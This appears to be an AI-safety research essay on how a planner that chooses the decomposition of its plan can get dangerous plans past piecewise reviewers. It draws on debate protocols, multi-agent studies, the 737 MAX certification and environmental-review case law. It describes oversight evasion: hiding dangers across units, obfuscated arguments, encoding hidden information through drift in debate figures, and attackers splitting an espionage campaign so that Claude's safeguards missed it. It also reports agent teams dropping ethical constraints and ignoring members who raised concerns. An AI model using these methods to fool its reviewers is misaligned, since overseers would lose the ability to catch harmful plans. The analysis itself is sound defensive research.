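Spera calls a set of capabilities minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but removing any one member would make it safe. The size of such a set corresponds to the order of an interaction. The hospital's three outages form such a set, as do any seven of the ten discharges. The match isn't perfect, because Spera assumes that a capability, once gained, is never lost, so his framework can't represent undoing a step or a generator that comes back on day 9.

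Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would probably make it impractical for large systems. This appears to be a mistake, because his own fast algorithm can decide it by testing the whole set, then testing it again with each member left out in turn. Finding all the minimally unsafe sets is the hard part, since there may be an enormous number of them.

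Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that run programs and message each other. Agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group. For instance, an agent might run a dangerous program only after receiving a certain message from a partner. Like Spera's proof, this result shows that checking parts separately can't guarantee that the whole is safe, but it doesn't show how often such checks fail in practice.

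Spera examined 900 records of tasks that used several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more other things jointly. That figure includes harmless dependencies as well as dangerous ones, and most were presumably harmless.

Software engineers have dealt with this problem, which they call feature interaction, for decades. Call waiting and call forwarding each work well alone, but if a customer has both and her line is busy, the next call may trigger both features. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) connects this work to the harness of an AI agent, the software that links a language model to its tools. Developers may test each change separately and still end up with an unsafe combination.

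Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct experimental evidence in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave single AI agents and teams of agents built on the same model 12 tasks in which the ethical choice conflicted with the profitable one. One team, for example, had to recommend news articles, and the fake ones tended to attract more readers. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who judged a sample of the business proposals agreed, giving the teams an average of 0.38 for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.72 for single agents.

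The way the teams divided the work is part of the explanation. A manager agent split each task into pieces, and the agents that received narrow pieces tended to drop any constraint that their instructions didn't mention. In the news task, single agents usually added fixed rules against misinformation, while the teams almost never did. Having agents review each other's work didn't solve the problem. The reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the result without checking whether it conflicted with their own part.

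The effect varied by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the difference in ethics scores nearly vanished in a medical task and in the consulting tasks, where it fell from 0.483 to 0.045, but it persisted in the news task. OpenAI's models showed a difference in only some scenarios. Shen and colleagues also observed teams ignoring members who raised ethical concerns, so the division of work wasn't the only cause. Many of the finished proposals were plainly objectionable when read whole. The study is better evidence that workers lose sight of constraints in a divided task than that reviewers miss dangers in a divided plan.

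In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from single agents to groups. In some of his cases, agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to coordinate. Anderson points out that they may have begun to misbehave before they found each other, so it is hard to say how much the group made them worse. In his clearest case, a hacking group used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out. The safeguards failed to stop the campaign because the attackers had chosen how to divide it.

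## What a planner can gain by choosing the decomposition

Leaving the division to the planner is the default, and it is often harmless. The case against it has five premises.

- P1. A task does not fix one decomposition of the plan that carries it out.
- P2. Some dangers show only in a unit that holds all the steps involved.
- P3. The planner can foresee which decompositions separate those steps.
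- P4. The planner gains from approval.
- P5. Reviewers do not look across units.
- C. Therefore, approval under a decomposition that the planner chose is weaker evidence of safety than approval under one that somebody chose independently.

P1 and P2 are the easiest to accept. Even six household steps can be grouped in 203 ways, and nobody could have seen the danger to the hospital's patients without looking at all three outages together. A good interface can weaken P2, but a planner that chooses the boundaries will normally write the interfaces too.

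P3 holds only for dangers the planner knows about. It can't separate two steps on purpose if it doesn't know they interact. If it does know, it only has to check that each unit looks ordinary without the others, which is probably much easier than designing the plan.

Whether P4 is true depends on what the planner is rewarded for. A planner rewarded only when its plans turned out well would benefit from reviewers finding the dangers in them. But results can take years, while reviewers' verdicts come immediately, so developers will be tempted to train planners on the verdicts, which would make P4 true.

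P5 almost follows from the method, since a reviewer who had time to compare her unit with all the others would hardly need the plan to be divided.

The premises show only that the planner could hide a danger and has a reason to, not that it will. Even so, a reviewer who can't rule out that the planner chose the boundaries to get its plan approved should treat approval as weaker evidence that the plan is safe. This holds only if an independent division would sometimes put the dangerous steps together. Otherwise, the planner's division would hide nothing that the independent one would reveal.

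### What an approval is worth

A hypothetical example shows how much evidence a reviewer can lose when the planner divides the plan. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, and that reviewers approve 95% of the safe plans no matter who divides them into steps. Also suppose that they approve 50% of the dangerous plans when an independent party divides them, and 95% when the planner does.

| | Independent division | Planner's division |
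|---|---|---|
| Safe plans approved, of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Dangerous plans approved, of 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Dangerous share of all approved plans | 5.5% | 10% |

Before review, the chance that a plan is dangerous is 10%. Approval under the independent division lowers it to about 5.5%. Under the planner's division it stays at 10%, so the review gives no information about whether the plan is dangerous. If the planner took special care over its dangerous plans and got 99% of them through, approval would raise the chance to 10.4%.

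A reviewer usually won't know whether the planner has placed the boundaries to hide something. Suppose the planner does this for one dangerous plan in five and divides the rest no worse than an outsider would. Then 59 of the 100 dangerous plans pass, and the risk after approval is 6.5%. Occasional abuse therefore removes some of the evidence that approval provides, but far from all of it.

The 50% figure for the independent division has some basis, because if someone cuts a long plan in half without regard to its dangers, any two given steps will land in different halves about half the time. For a danger that needs three steps, about three quarters of such divisions separate at least one of them from the others, and approval lowers the risk only to about 8%. The planner therefore gains most where an independent division had a fair chance of exposing the danger. Reviewers would miss a danger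 that involves many steps under almost any division, so the planner gains little by choosing the division itself.

### Selection without malice

All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a company's planner has accidentally acquired two habits of dividing plans. The *joined* style tends to keep interacting steps together, and the *scattered* style tends to separate them. Reviewers approve 5% of dangerous plans in the joined style and 95% in the scattered style. They approve 95% of safe plans in either style. If a tenth of the plans in each style are dangerous, reviewers approve 86% of joined plans and 95% of scattered ones.

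The company now trains each new version of the planner on the plans reviewers approved, so each style's share grows in proportion to its approvals. At the start, one plan in ten is scattered.

| Rounds of training | Scattered plans | Plans approved | Dangerous share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 87% | 1.6% |
| 23 | 52% | 91% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 94% | 94% | 9.5% |

The share of dangerous plans among those approved has risen sixfold, although the planner writes no more dangerous plans than before. The company would probably take the rising approval rate for progress. Nobody set out to hide anything or had to foresee which divisions separate which steps, because repeated selection had the effect attributed to foresight in P3. The company could prevent this by training the planner on the harm that approved plans cause, but only if the harm came soon enough and somebody traced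 it back to the plan.

Inspecting the divisions themselves may not help much. In experiments on programming tasks, monitors that saw only how a model had divided the work could barely tell malicious divisions from honest ones. A scattered style that arose by selection might be even harder to recognise, since it has no malicious purpose to detect.

### What an honest planner knows

An honest planner probably knows better than anyone where its plan divides naturally. In 1962 Herbert Simon observed that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that the elements within one part affect each other much more than they affect elements elsewhere. Good boundaries in such a plan are those that few interactions cross, and finding them requires understanding the plan. An outsider who divides it by page or by date may separate more of the steps that are dangerous in combination, and may also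 give reviewers fragments that make no sense, which they then reject.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plans are dangerous. If an outsider divides the plans into steps badly, reviewers might approve only 60% of the safe plans and half of the dangerous ones. They would then reject 360 safe plans, and an approved plan would still have an 8.5% chance of being dangerous, down from 10% before review. If an honest planner's own division led them to approve 95% of the safe plans and 20% of the dangerous ones, that chance would fall to 2.3%. An outsider's independence therefore helps little unless the outsider is also competent at dividing plans.

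A planner's division can be better than even a competent outsider's if enough planners are honest. Suppose the outsider's division lets half of the dangerous plans through review, an honest planner's lets through 20%, and a dishonest planner's lets through 95%. Letting planners divide their own plans then does better on average only if honest planners wrote more than 60% of the dangerous plans. This condition is hard to meet because dishonest planners presumably write more than their share of those plans. It might therefore be a mistake for a company to let all its planners choose the division, even if nine in ten of them are honest.

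A division that suits the people carrying out a plan may also not suit the reviewers looking for danger. For example, it makes sense to give all the plumbing to one firm and all the wiring to another, but if reviewers then judge the plan firm by firm, nobody is responsible for checking how the plumbing affects the wiring. An honest planner can still divide a plan this way, because it was thinking about the work when it wrote the plan.

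### Redesigning the plan instead

A planner that no longer controls where its plan is divided for review can still change the plan itself. If it knows that reviewers will group the steps by date, it can put the dangerous ones on different dates. Even without knowing the grouping, it can spread the danger over more steps or put it all inside one long step.

This limits what reviewers gain by taking the choice of division away from the planner, but it doesn't give the planner a reason to prefer an imposed division. Any plan that would pass under imposed boundaries would also pass if the planner could choose, since it could choose the same ones. But many plans that pass under the planner's boundaries would fail under imposed ones.

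Redrawing a boundary also has no drawback for the planner, because the same actions follow and have the same effects. Redesigning the plan changes what happens. Moving a step to another week may delay everything after it, and a plan that needs six steps to go right is less reliable than one that needs three. How much protection this gives depends on how many different plans would serve the planner's purpose equally well, and for a superhuman planner there may be many. Reviewers can at least keep it from designing around a known division by choosing the units only after the plan is final, or by searching in a way the planner can't predict.

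### Freedom within a correct verdict

The stronger participants in a debate have a similar freedom. Suppose a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true arguments would establish that the bridge is unsafe, and she can pick the ones that suggest neglect. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give this example in their theoretical paper *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, and prove that a debater can pursue a second aim like this while still winning honestly enough to satisfy the rules.

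In this form of debate, one AI system makes a claim about the result of a long computation that involves chance. At each step of the computation, it states the probability that the next digit is a 1. An opponent may challenge any one of these figures, and the judge then checks only that figure, by sampling. Small errors don't count, because neither the debater nor the judge can estimate a probability exactly.

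The debater can exploit this tolerance by raising every figure slightly if some unrelated hypothesis is true and lowering every figure slightly if it is false. It wins about as often as before, but someone who reads the whole transcript can learn about the hypothesis from these shifts. If each shift has size Δ and the debate has T steps, the information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling that depends on how uncertain the hypothesis was at the start. Only tiny shifts are sure to pass. Even in the most favourable case the theorem covers, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so it takes nearly six million steps for Δ²T to reach 1.

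As a remedy, Holland and colleagues would let the opponent also challenge the average error over a run of recent steps. This is like checking the messenger's total instead of each measurement. With this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose drift is large enough for the check to detect wins at most once in 150 debates. Longer runs expose smaller drifts but give the judge more work. The guarantee covers only a steady drift in one direction, so a debater who alternated between raising and lowering the figures in a fixed pattern would presumably escape it.

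The paper supports P1 only by analogy, since it is about what a transcript reveals and doesn't discuss dividing plans. A rule that rewards the right outcome leaves many ways to reach it, and whoever chooses among them can use that choice for another purpose. The verdict in these debates stays reliable, whereas a planner's choice of boundaries between steps can make the verdict wrong.

### How the 737 MAX reached its reviewers

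Human organisations provide a rough test of P3, P4 and P5, because they also have reviewers who see only parts of complicated proposals. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), a software function that could push the aircraft's nose down. It relied on a sensor that measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

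The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017. After the crashes, it asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how that had happened. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA had some information about MCAS, but it was fragmented and went to "disconnected groups", which made it hard for anyone to grasp what the function could do. Boeing presented each change separately and showed that it complied with the relevant rule. Nobody assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function.

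The certification rules set one of the most important boundaries in the review. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the review covers the changes and whatever the changes affect. Boeing had not changed the angle sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the review did not cover them. But the sensors affected MCAS, because a false reading could activate it. The panel recommended that future reviews also cover the areas that affect a change.

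Another boundary separated earlier and later versions of MCAS. Boeing's safety assessment covered a version that worked only at high speed. The company extended the function to low speeds during flight tests, and the FAA eventually certified a still later version, but Boeing did not update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. Boeing had also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the pilots would rebalance the aircraft after each. If they did not, the effects would accumulate, like those of the discharges into the river.

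These findings support P5, and the staffing figures help explain it. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that the FAA had authorised to certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and they were also responsible for Boeing's other airliners.

The panel also believed that if FAA staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moved, could overpower the elevator, which the pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The five-premise argument predicts that a fuller view would make this kind of difference, but the panel was writing after two crashes had revealed the problem.

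The description of MCAS could have become fragmented without anyone wishing to hide a danger. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing followed a common practice and certified the new model largely by revising the old model's documents, so information about MCAS ended up in several of them. The panel also found that Boeing and the FAA followed the existing rules in treating the MAX as a modified aircraft instead of a new type.

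The way Boeing described MCAS is better evidence of purpose. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes an email about a 2013 meeting, which investigators for the House of Representatives found. The email warned that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "greater certification and training impact". Boeing staff instead described it as an addition to an existing system. According to AirInsight, one of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA agreed to this. The email supports P4 and part of P3 because it shows that people at Boeing foresaw that a description would affect how closely others looked, but it doesn't show that they foresaw the crashes.

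Boeing later admitted conspiring to defraud the FAA group that evaluated the aircraft for pilot training, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The department said that two of Boeing's technical pilots had deceived this group about MCAS. There is no comparable proof that Boeing scattered its certification papers to mislead the other reviewers.

FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports on a separate review that judged the process effective. The two reviews may disagree less than it seems. The joint panel also thought the process worked for discrete changes, and its complaint was about their cumulative effects and how the systems fitted together.

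### Where a project ends

Environmental law has dealt with developers splitting projects for decades. Since 1985, European law has required authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain projects before approving them, and many of the requirements apply only to projects above a stated size. A developer who knows the threshold knows how small each piece has to be, so P3 is easy to satisfy. P4 is also easy to satisfy, because avoiding an assessment saves time and money.

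In 2004 the European Court of Justice ruled against Spain over a railway between Valencia and Tarragona. Spain had not assessed the environmental impact of a section of about 13 kilometres, which it considered an improvement to an existing line. The Court said that if short sections were exempt, a government could avoid assessing any long railway by dividing it into short ones. The Court did not need to find that Spain had divided the line for that purpose.

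A power line between Italy and Austria shows that such a boundary can arise by accident. Austrian law required an environmental assessment for lines longer than 15 kilometres. The whole line was well over that length, but only about 7 kilometres lay in Austria. In 2009 the Court held that Austria could not exempt its part for that reason. Otherwise, the national border would have had the same effect as deliberately splitting the project to avoid an assessment.

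A recent American case concerns who decides how far a review extends. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of what they approve. The Surface Transportation Board approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, but a lower court held that it should also have considered the effects of related projects at either end, such as oil wells and refineries. On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that judgment 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the Act did not require the Board to consider projects separate from the railway in time or place. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that an agency may also leave out the effects of projects beyond its control.

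The agency decides where the review stops, and courts must accept its decision if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a phrase that Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* quotes from the judgment. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* traces this deference to a 1976 case. Although the agency formally sets the scope, it starts from an application in which the developer has already settled what counts as the project. P5 also gains legal backing, because an agency may consider separate projects nearby but has no duty to do so.

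There are good reasons for such a rule. The Board can't forbid anyone to drill a well, and a review that followed every consequence of a railway would never end. Other authorities may well assess the wells and refineries. But the railway may make it worthwhile to drill for oil that would otherwise stay in the ground, and if each authority assesses only its own project, the full combined effect may not appear in any assessment.

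The Court's holding does not rest on a finding that anyone split a project to escape review, and wells, railways and refineries often belong to different companies for ordinary commercial reasons. An AI planner could still exploit a similar rule by submitting the wells, the railway and the refineries as three separate plans, without changing how any one plan is divided into steps.

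## Letting the planner decompose and an opponent object

A planner has the best information about its own plan, so there is a case for letting it divide the plan into steps while a rival system can object to the divisions. Researchers have studied this arrangement since 2018 under the name "debate". Nearly all their results concern arguments, where a claim is split into sub-claims, and extending them to plans of action is mostly inference.

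### One path through a large argument

In a *recursive debate*, an AI system called the proposer makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims that together support it. A rival AI system, the opponent, picks a sub-claim to contest. The proposer then splits that sub-claim, and the two repeat the process until the contested sub-claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide. If the judge finds it true, the proposer wins the whole debate. Otherwise the opponent wins.

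*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large software change. The opponent says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function line by line to show that the value is right. The opponent replies that one line calls a library function that doesn't behave as the proposer says. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the opponent answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to look up the version number.

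If every claim splits into ten and there are six levels, the full argument ends in a million simple claims, and the judge sees one of them. Her verdict is useful only if the opponent chose well at all six levels. In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always choose well.

When an argument is short enough to write out in full, the debaters don't need recursion. The proposer writes down every step, the opponent points to one, and the judge checks it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) applies this to a researcher's plan for finding out whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear flaws and analyse the rest. An AI system that carries out the plan has to predict many human judgments, such as whether a study is clearly flawed, and the opponent has to find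 only one wrong prediction. In another version, the AI system also writes the plan and justifies each step, and the opponent may contest the justifications too. This is close to reviewing a plan step by step, but the debaters argue over whether the plan answers the researcher's question, not whether it does harm.

A full argument may be far too long to write out if the proposer reached its answer by shortcuts people can't follow. Recursion was supposed to handle those cases.

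### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them, but they had no fix for one, the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater could often split a false claim so that both sides knew there was an error somewhere but neither could find it.

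One of their examples, slightly tidied here, uses a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no practical method is known for finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it is prime and offers two sub-claims, that it has no prime factor up to some number X and that it has none between X and its square root. If both were true, the number would be prime, so at least one is false. The honest debater can't say which, because if she could always tell, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor.

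Their logical example shows how far this can go. Let F be any false claim, and let A be a claim that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. The dishonest debater supports F with two sub-claims:

1. A.
2. If A, then F.

In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So sub-claim 2 is false if A is true, and sub-claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is false, and an opponent who knows nothing about A has a 50% chance of picking it. Whichever sub-claim the opponent picks, the dishonest debater splits it again the same way, using two more claims, B and C, that are equally likely to be true or false.

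| | Sub-claim | False only when |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| 1.2 | If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| 2.1 | If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| 2.2 | If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

The conditions in the last column cover every possibility and never overlap, so exactly one of the four sub-claims is false, and each has a one in four chance of being false. After ten rounds of splitting there would be 1,024 sub-claims, and still only one would be false.

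Sentences like these would fool nobody, but Barnes and Christiano saw natural-sounding versions in the physics debates. To build such an argument, a debater finds a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong, argues that it supports their answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has been allowed so many false assumptions that they can prove anything.

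Banning such arguments would also ban many honest ones. An honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims before a single branch was finished, and an error in any one of many places could make this sort of argument fail. The two kinds look alike to the judge because in both, the proposer says that errors are unlikely, the opponent says that there must be one somewhere, and whatever the judge checks is almost always true. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an argument deserves trust only if it is small enough to search at random or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Barnes added in a comment that iterated amplification has the same weakness when a question is split into parts that include questions the system can't answer.

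*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempted remedy, in which the opponent gives the proposer similar problems with planted solutions. For the 617-digit number, the opponent could multiply two large primes of its own and ask the proposer whether the product has a factor below X. If the proposer can't answer, it was bluffing about the original number. The method works for only some kinds of problem.

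Obfuscation also makes P3 less important than it seemed. P3 is the premise that the planner can foresee which divisions separate the dangerous steps. But a planner that knows only that its plan is dangerous, not why, may still be able to split the claim "this plan is safe" so that nobody can find the false part.

### True claims that mislead together

Two of the problems that Barnes and Christiano did address are the closest their work comes to interactions between units. One is that a debater can make several true claims that together suggest something false, which leaves an opponent who must pick one of them with nothing to attack. They solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer to the main question is better in light of these sub-claims. The opponent may contest that question instead of a sub-claim.

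The hospital's plan would need a rule of this kind. The planner could truthfully claim that each of units A to D is tolerable by itself. With the extra question, the opponent could accept all four claims but contest premise 3, the inference from them to the safety of the whole plan, and then describe what happens on day 11. The opponent would still have to notice the three outages to raise this objection.

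The other problem is that two sub-claims may depend on each other. Suppose the dishonest debater relies on A and B, and the honest debater is sure that they can't both be true but doesn't know which is false. If she gives each a 50% chance, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters answer each question assuming the earlier answers were correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance, and that B has no chance if A is true.

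A reviewer of plans could do the same and judge each unit assuming that the earlier ones go ahead. The reviewer of the hospital's unit D would then judge an hour without the grid assuming that the generator and the batteries are away, and she would refuse. But she would first have to know what the earlier units do. In a long plan, that means either reading most of it or relying on good interfaces.

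A third rule deals with ambiguous words. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent may later question that copy, which has no record of the debate after that point. If one unit of a plan mentions "the kitchen sockets" and another "circuit 3", an opponent could ask the copy which wires it meant, and the copy couldn't adjust its answer to suit the later debate.

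### Judges who saw one step each

An older experiment shows how hard it can be to object to an omission. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), the research organisation Ought tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. The experiment involved no AI systems. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a tree of sub-claims and short quotations to support the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. The claim passed only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

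Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 of them for true claims and 25 for false ones. The largest version of each tree had two levels and about four steps on average. At least four people judged each step, so Ought had to decide how to combine their judgments and what threshold to set for acceptance. The results depended heavily on those choices. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

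| How Ought combined the judgments of each step | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Setting fitted afterwards for high precision | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 25th percentile must reach 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Median must reach 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 |

With the fitted setting, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but Ought chose that setting after seeing the data. A precision of 0.60 is not much better than the 0.49 that accepting every claim would have given. Finer division didn't clearly help either. When the judges saw quotations directly supporting the main claim, with no sub-claims in between, the best setting gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36. That result differs from the one for the larger trees by only one true claim and one false claim.

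Ought examined nine false claims that judges had wrongly accepted under an ordinary setting. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked the absence of key evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The sub-claims mentioned the film's politics and Ebert's excitement that the film was spreading despite the ban, but they gave no evidence that he was glad because of the politics. In fact, he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could not point out the missing evidence, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a quotation can't show that the review lacks something.

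In another case, the quotations described some activists as "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support a claim that they were in high school. Other remarks in the review showed that they were older, such as a mention that one had graduated from college, but these were scattered through the text and the opposing expert couldn't fit them into a 200-character rebuttal. An interaction that spans a long stretch of a plan causes the same kind of trouble, since no short extract contains it.

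Ought's staff wrote the claims and the trees, and they knew what the experiment was for. Because of this and the small sample, the numbers are weak evidence about today's systems. A more durable lesson is that an opponent who may only point at parts of a plan can't easily object to what the parts leave out. Ought suggested letting opponents make their own claims.

### Odds instead of accusations

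Obfuscated arguments work because the opponent has to say where the error is. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a protocol that moves this burden to the proposer, called the prover. The prover splits a claim into sub-claims as before. The opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must pick a sub-claim and say whether its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. The prover gains points if it is right about the direction and loses points if it is wrong, in proportion to the size of the estimate's error.

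In the logical example with four sub-claims, the estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 75% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and objects that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 the three times in four that the sub-claim is true and loses 0.75 the one time in four that it is false. On average it gains nothing, because it can't tell which sub-claim is false either.

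An honest prover can still lose a delicate argument. Suppose it has a correct argument with 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true. A dishonest estimator says that one of them is false, but that it doesn't know which, so each has a 99% chance of being true. The estimator has denied the conclusion outright, but its estimate for each sub-claim is off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by exposing the error.

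The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only *stable* decompositions. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors are correlated, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance. For the argument with 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that stability matters for usefulness, not for safety. If the prover has no stable way to split a true claim, the debate will fail to establish it, but this doesn't help a dishonest prover establish a false one.

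The paper's first version defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's work may also grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims in a split, so the prover has to split claims into a few pieces at a time.

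The estimator must also match the prover closely. In reply to a comment on the 2025 post, Irving said that if the prover were a stronger or very different model, it could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. A superhuman planner therefore needs an opponent of similar ability.

### A veto over fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true, and a rule agreed at the start combines these answers into a verdict. The opponent can then either show that the split is too sensitive to errors, in which case the proposer loses at once, or choose a sub-claim for the next round. A human judge decides the last round.

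The main example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the proposer says that 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 statements are lies. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than 1 in 4, of finding a lie. But if the proposer says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie is enough to change the verdict, and a random pick has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, so the opponent can have that split rejected.

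The measure behind this is *fractional block sensitivity*, which equals ρ in the definition of stability. A set of sub-claims is a block if reversing all of them would overturn the conclusion. The opponent gives each sub-claim a weight, making the total as small as possible while the weights in every block add up to at least 1. That total is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, any 17 form a block, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 supporting papers, each paper is a block by itself and gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

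The opponent can also use the weights to choose which sub-claim to challenge. If the conclusion is false, the false sub-claims form a block, and their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of ρ. An opponent who picks a sub-claim at random, in proportion to the weights, therefore has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. The opponent needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't have to know which part is wrong.

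The chances multiply across levels, so a single run on an argument with *d* levels exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. Li and colleagues show that about ρ^d log *n* runs make a missed lie very unlikely, where *n* is the length of the question. For claims that split into 99 sub-claims, with ρ equal to 4, the numbers are as follows.

| Levels | Simple claims in the full argument | Chance that one run exposes a lie | Runs needed for a 99% chance |
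|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 in 4 | 17 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 1 in 16 | 72 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 5 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 |

If the judge never makes a mistake, an honest proposer who can answer every sub-claim correctly and stays within the limit wins every run, so a single lost run is enough to expose a lie. Unlike the guarantee of the 2025 protocol, this one applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. A guarantee for each question would be valuable for reviewing plans, because one that holds only on average could still fail on a plan that leads to catastrophe.

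Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the judge needs on the order of ρ^d judgments to be reliable, even if she can see the whole argument and an honest opponent helps her. The proof assumes that the only way to learn what a person would say about a simple claim is to ask them, and that the simple claims are all different questions.

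### One false claim in 286

Li and colleagues don't discuss reviewing action plans, so applying their measure to the hospital is an extrapolation. The claim to debate would be that the hospital's twelve-step plan is safe.

Suppose the planner splits this claim into four, one for each unit, such as "unit A is harmless by itself". The claim requires all four to be true, so ρ is 4, which a reasonable limit would allow. All four are true, yet the plan kills patients. The protocol doesn't cover this case, because it requires a rule that gives the right verdict whenever the sub-claims are judged correctly. Premise 3 serves as that rule, and here it is false. The measure of sensitivity can't reveal this because it assumes the rule is correct. If the judge accepts the rule, the planner wins every run.

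To make the rule valid, the planner has to include claims about how steps interact. Leaving aside single steps and larger groups, the planner could claim that each of the 286 pairs and triples of the twelve steps is harmless. This makes the rule valid, but one false sub-claim is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 286. Only the sub-claim about steps 3, 7 and 11 is false, and a random pick has a 1 in 286 chance of finding it. Reaching a 99% chance of finding it would take 1,315 runs, whereas a judge who read the whole list would need 286 judgments. Under the assumptions of Li and colleagues, no protocol could be right 99% of the time with fewer than 281 judgments.

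The planner could make each split look less sensitive by dividing the list in two, then each half in two, and so on. Every split would then have a ρ of only 2, but there would be nine levels, and 2^9 is 512. Limiting each split's sensitivity therefore does little without a limit on the number of levels.

An opponent who had spotted the three outages could choose that triple straight away, and one run would settle the matter. The veto is for dangers that the opponent can't locate. Its value for plans depends on how often a capable opponent would fail to locate a danger that a human reviewer could recognise, which is an open question.

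The assumption that each judgment must be worked out separately is also too pessimistic for most plans, since a competent reviewer can quickly dismiss many combinations. She can sometimes ask for a better list. If she already knows that power is what matters, she can have the planner claim, for each of the 16 days until the generator returns, that intensive care has power throughout the day. This gives 16 sub-claims, so ρ is 16, and the claim about day 11 is false. But the list covers only loss of power, the danger she already had in mind.

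### Arguments that the rule shuts out

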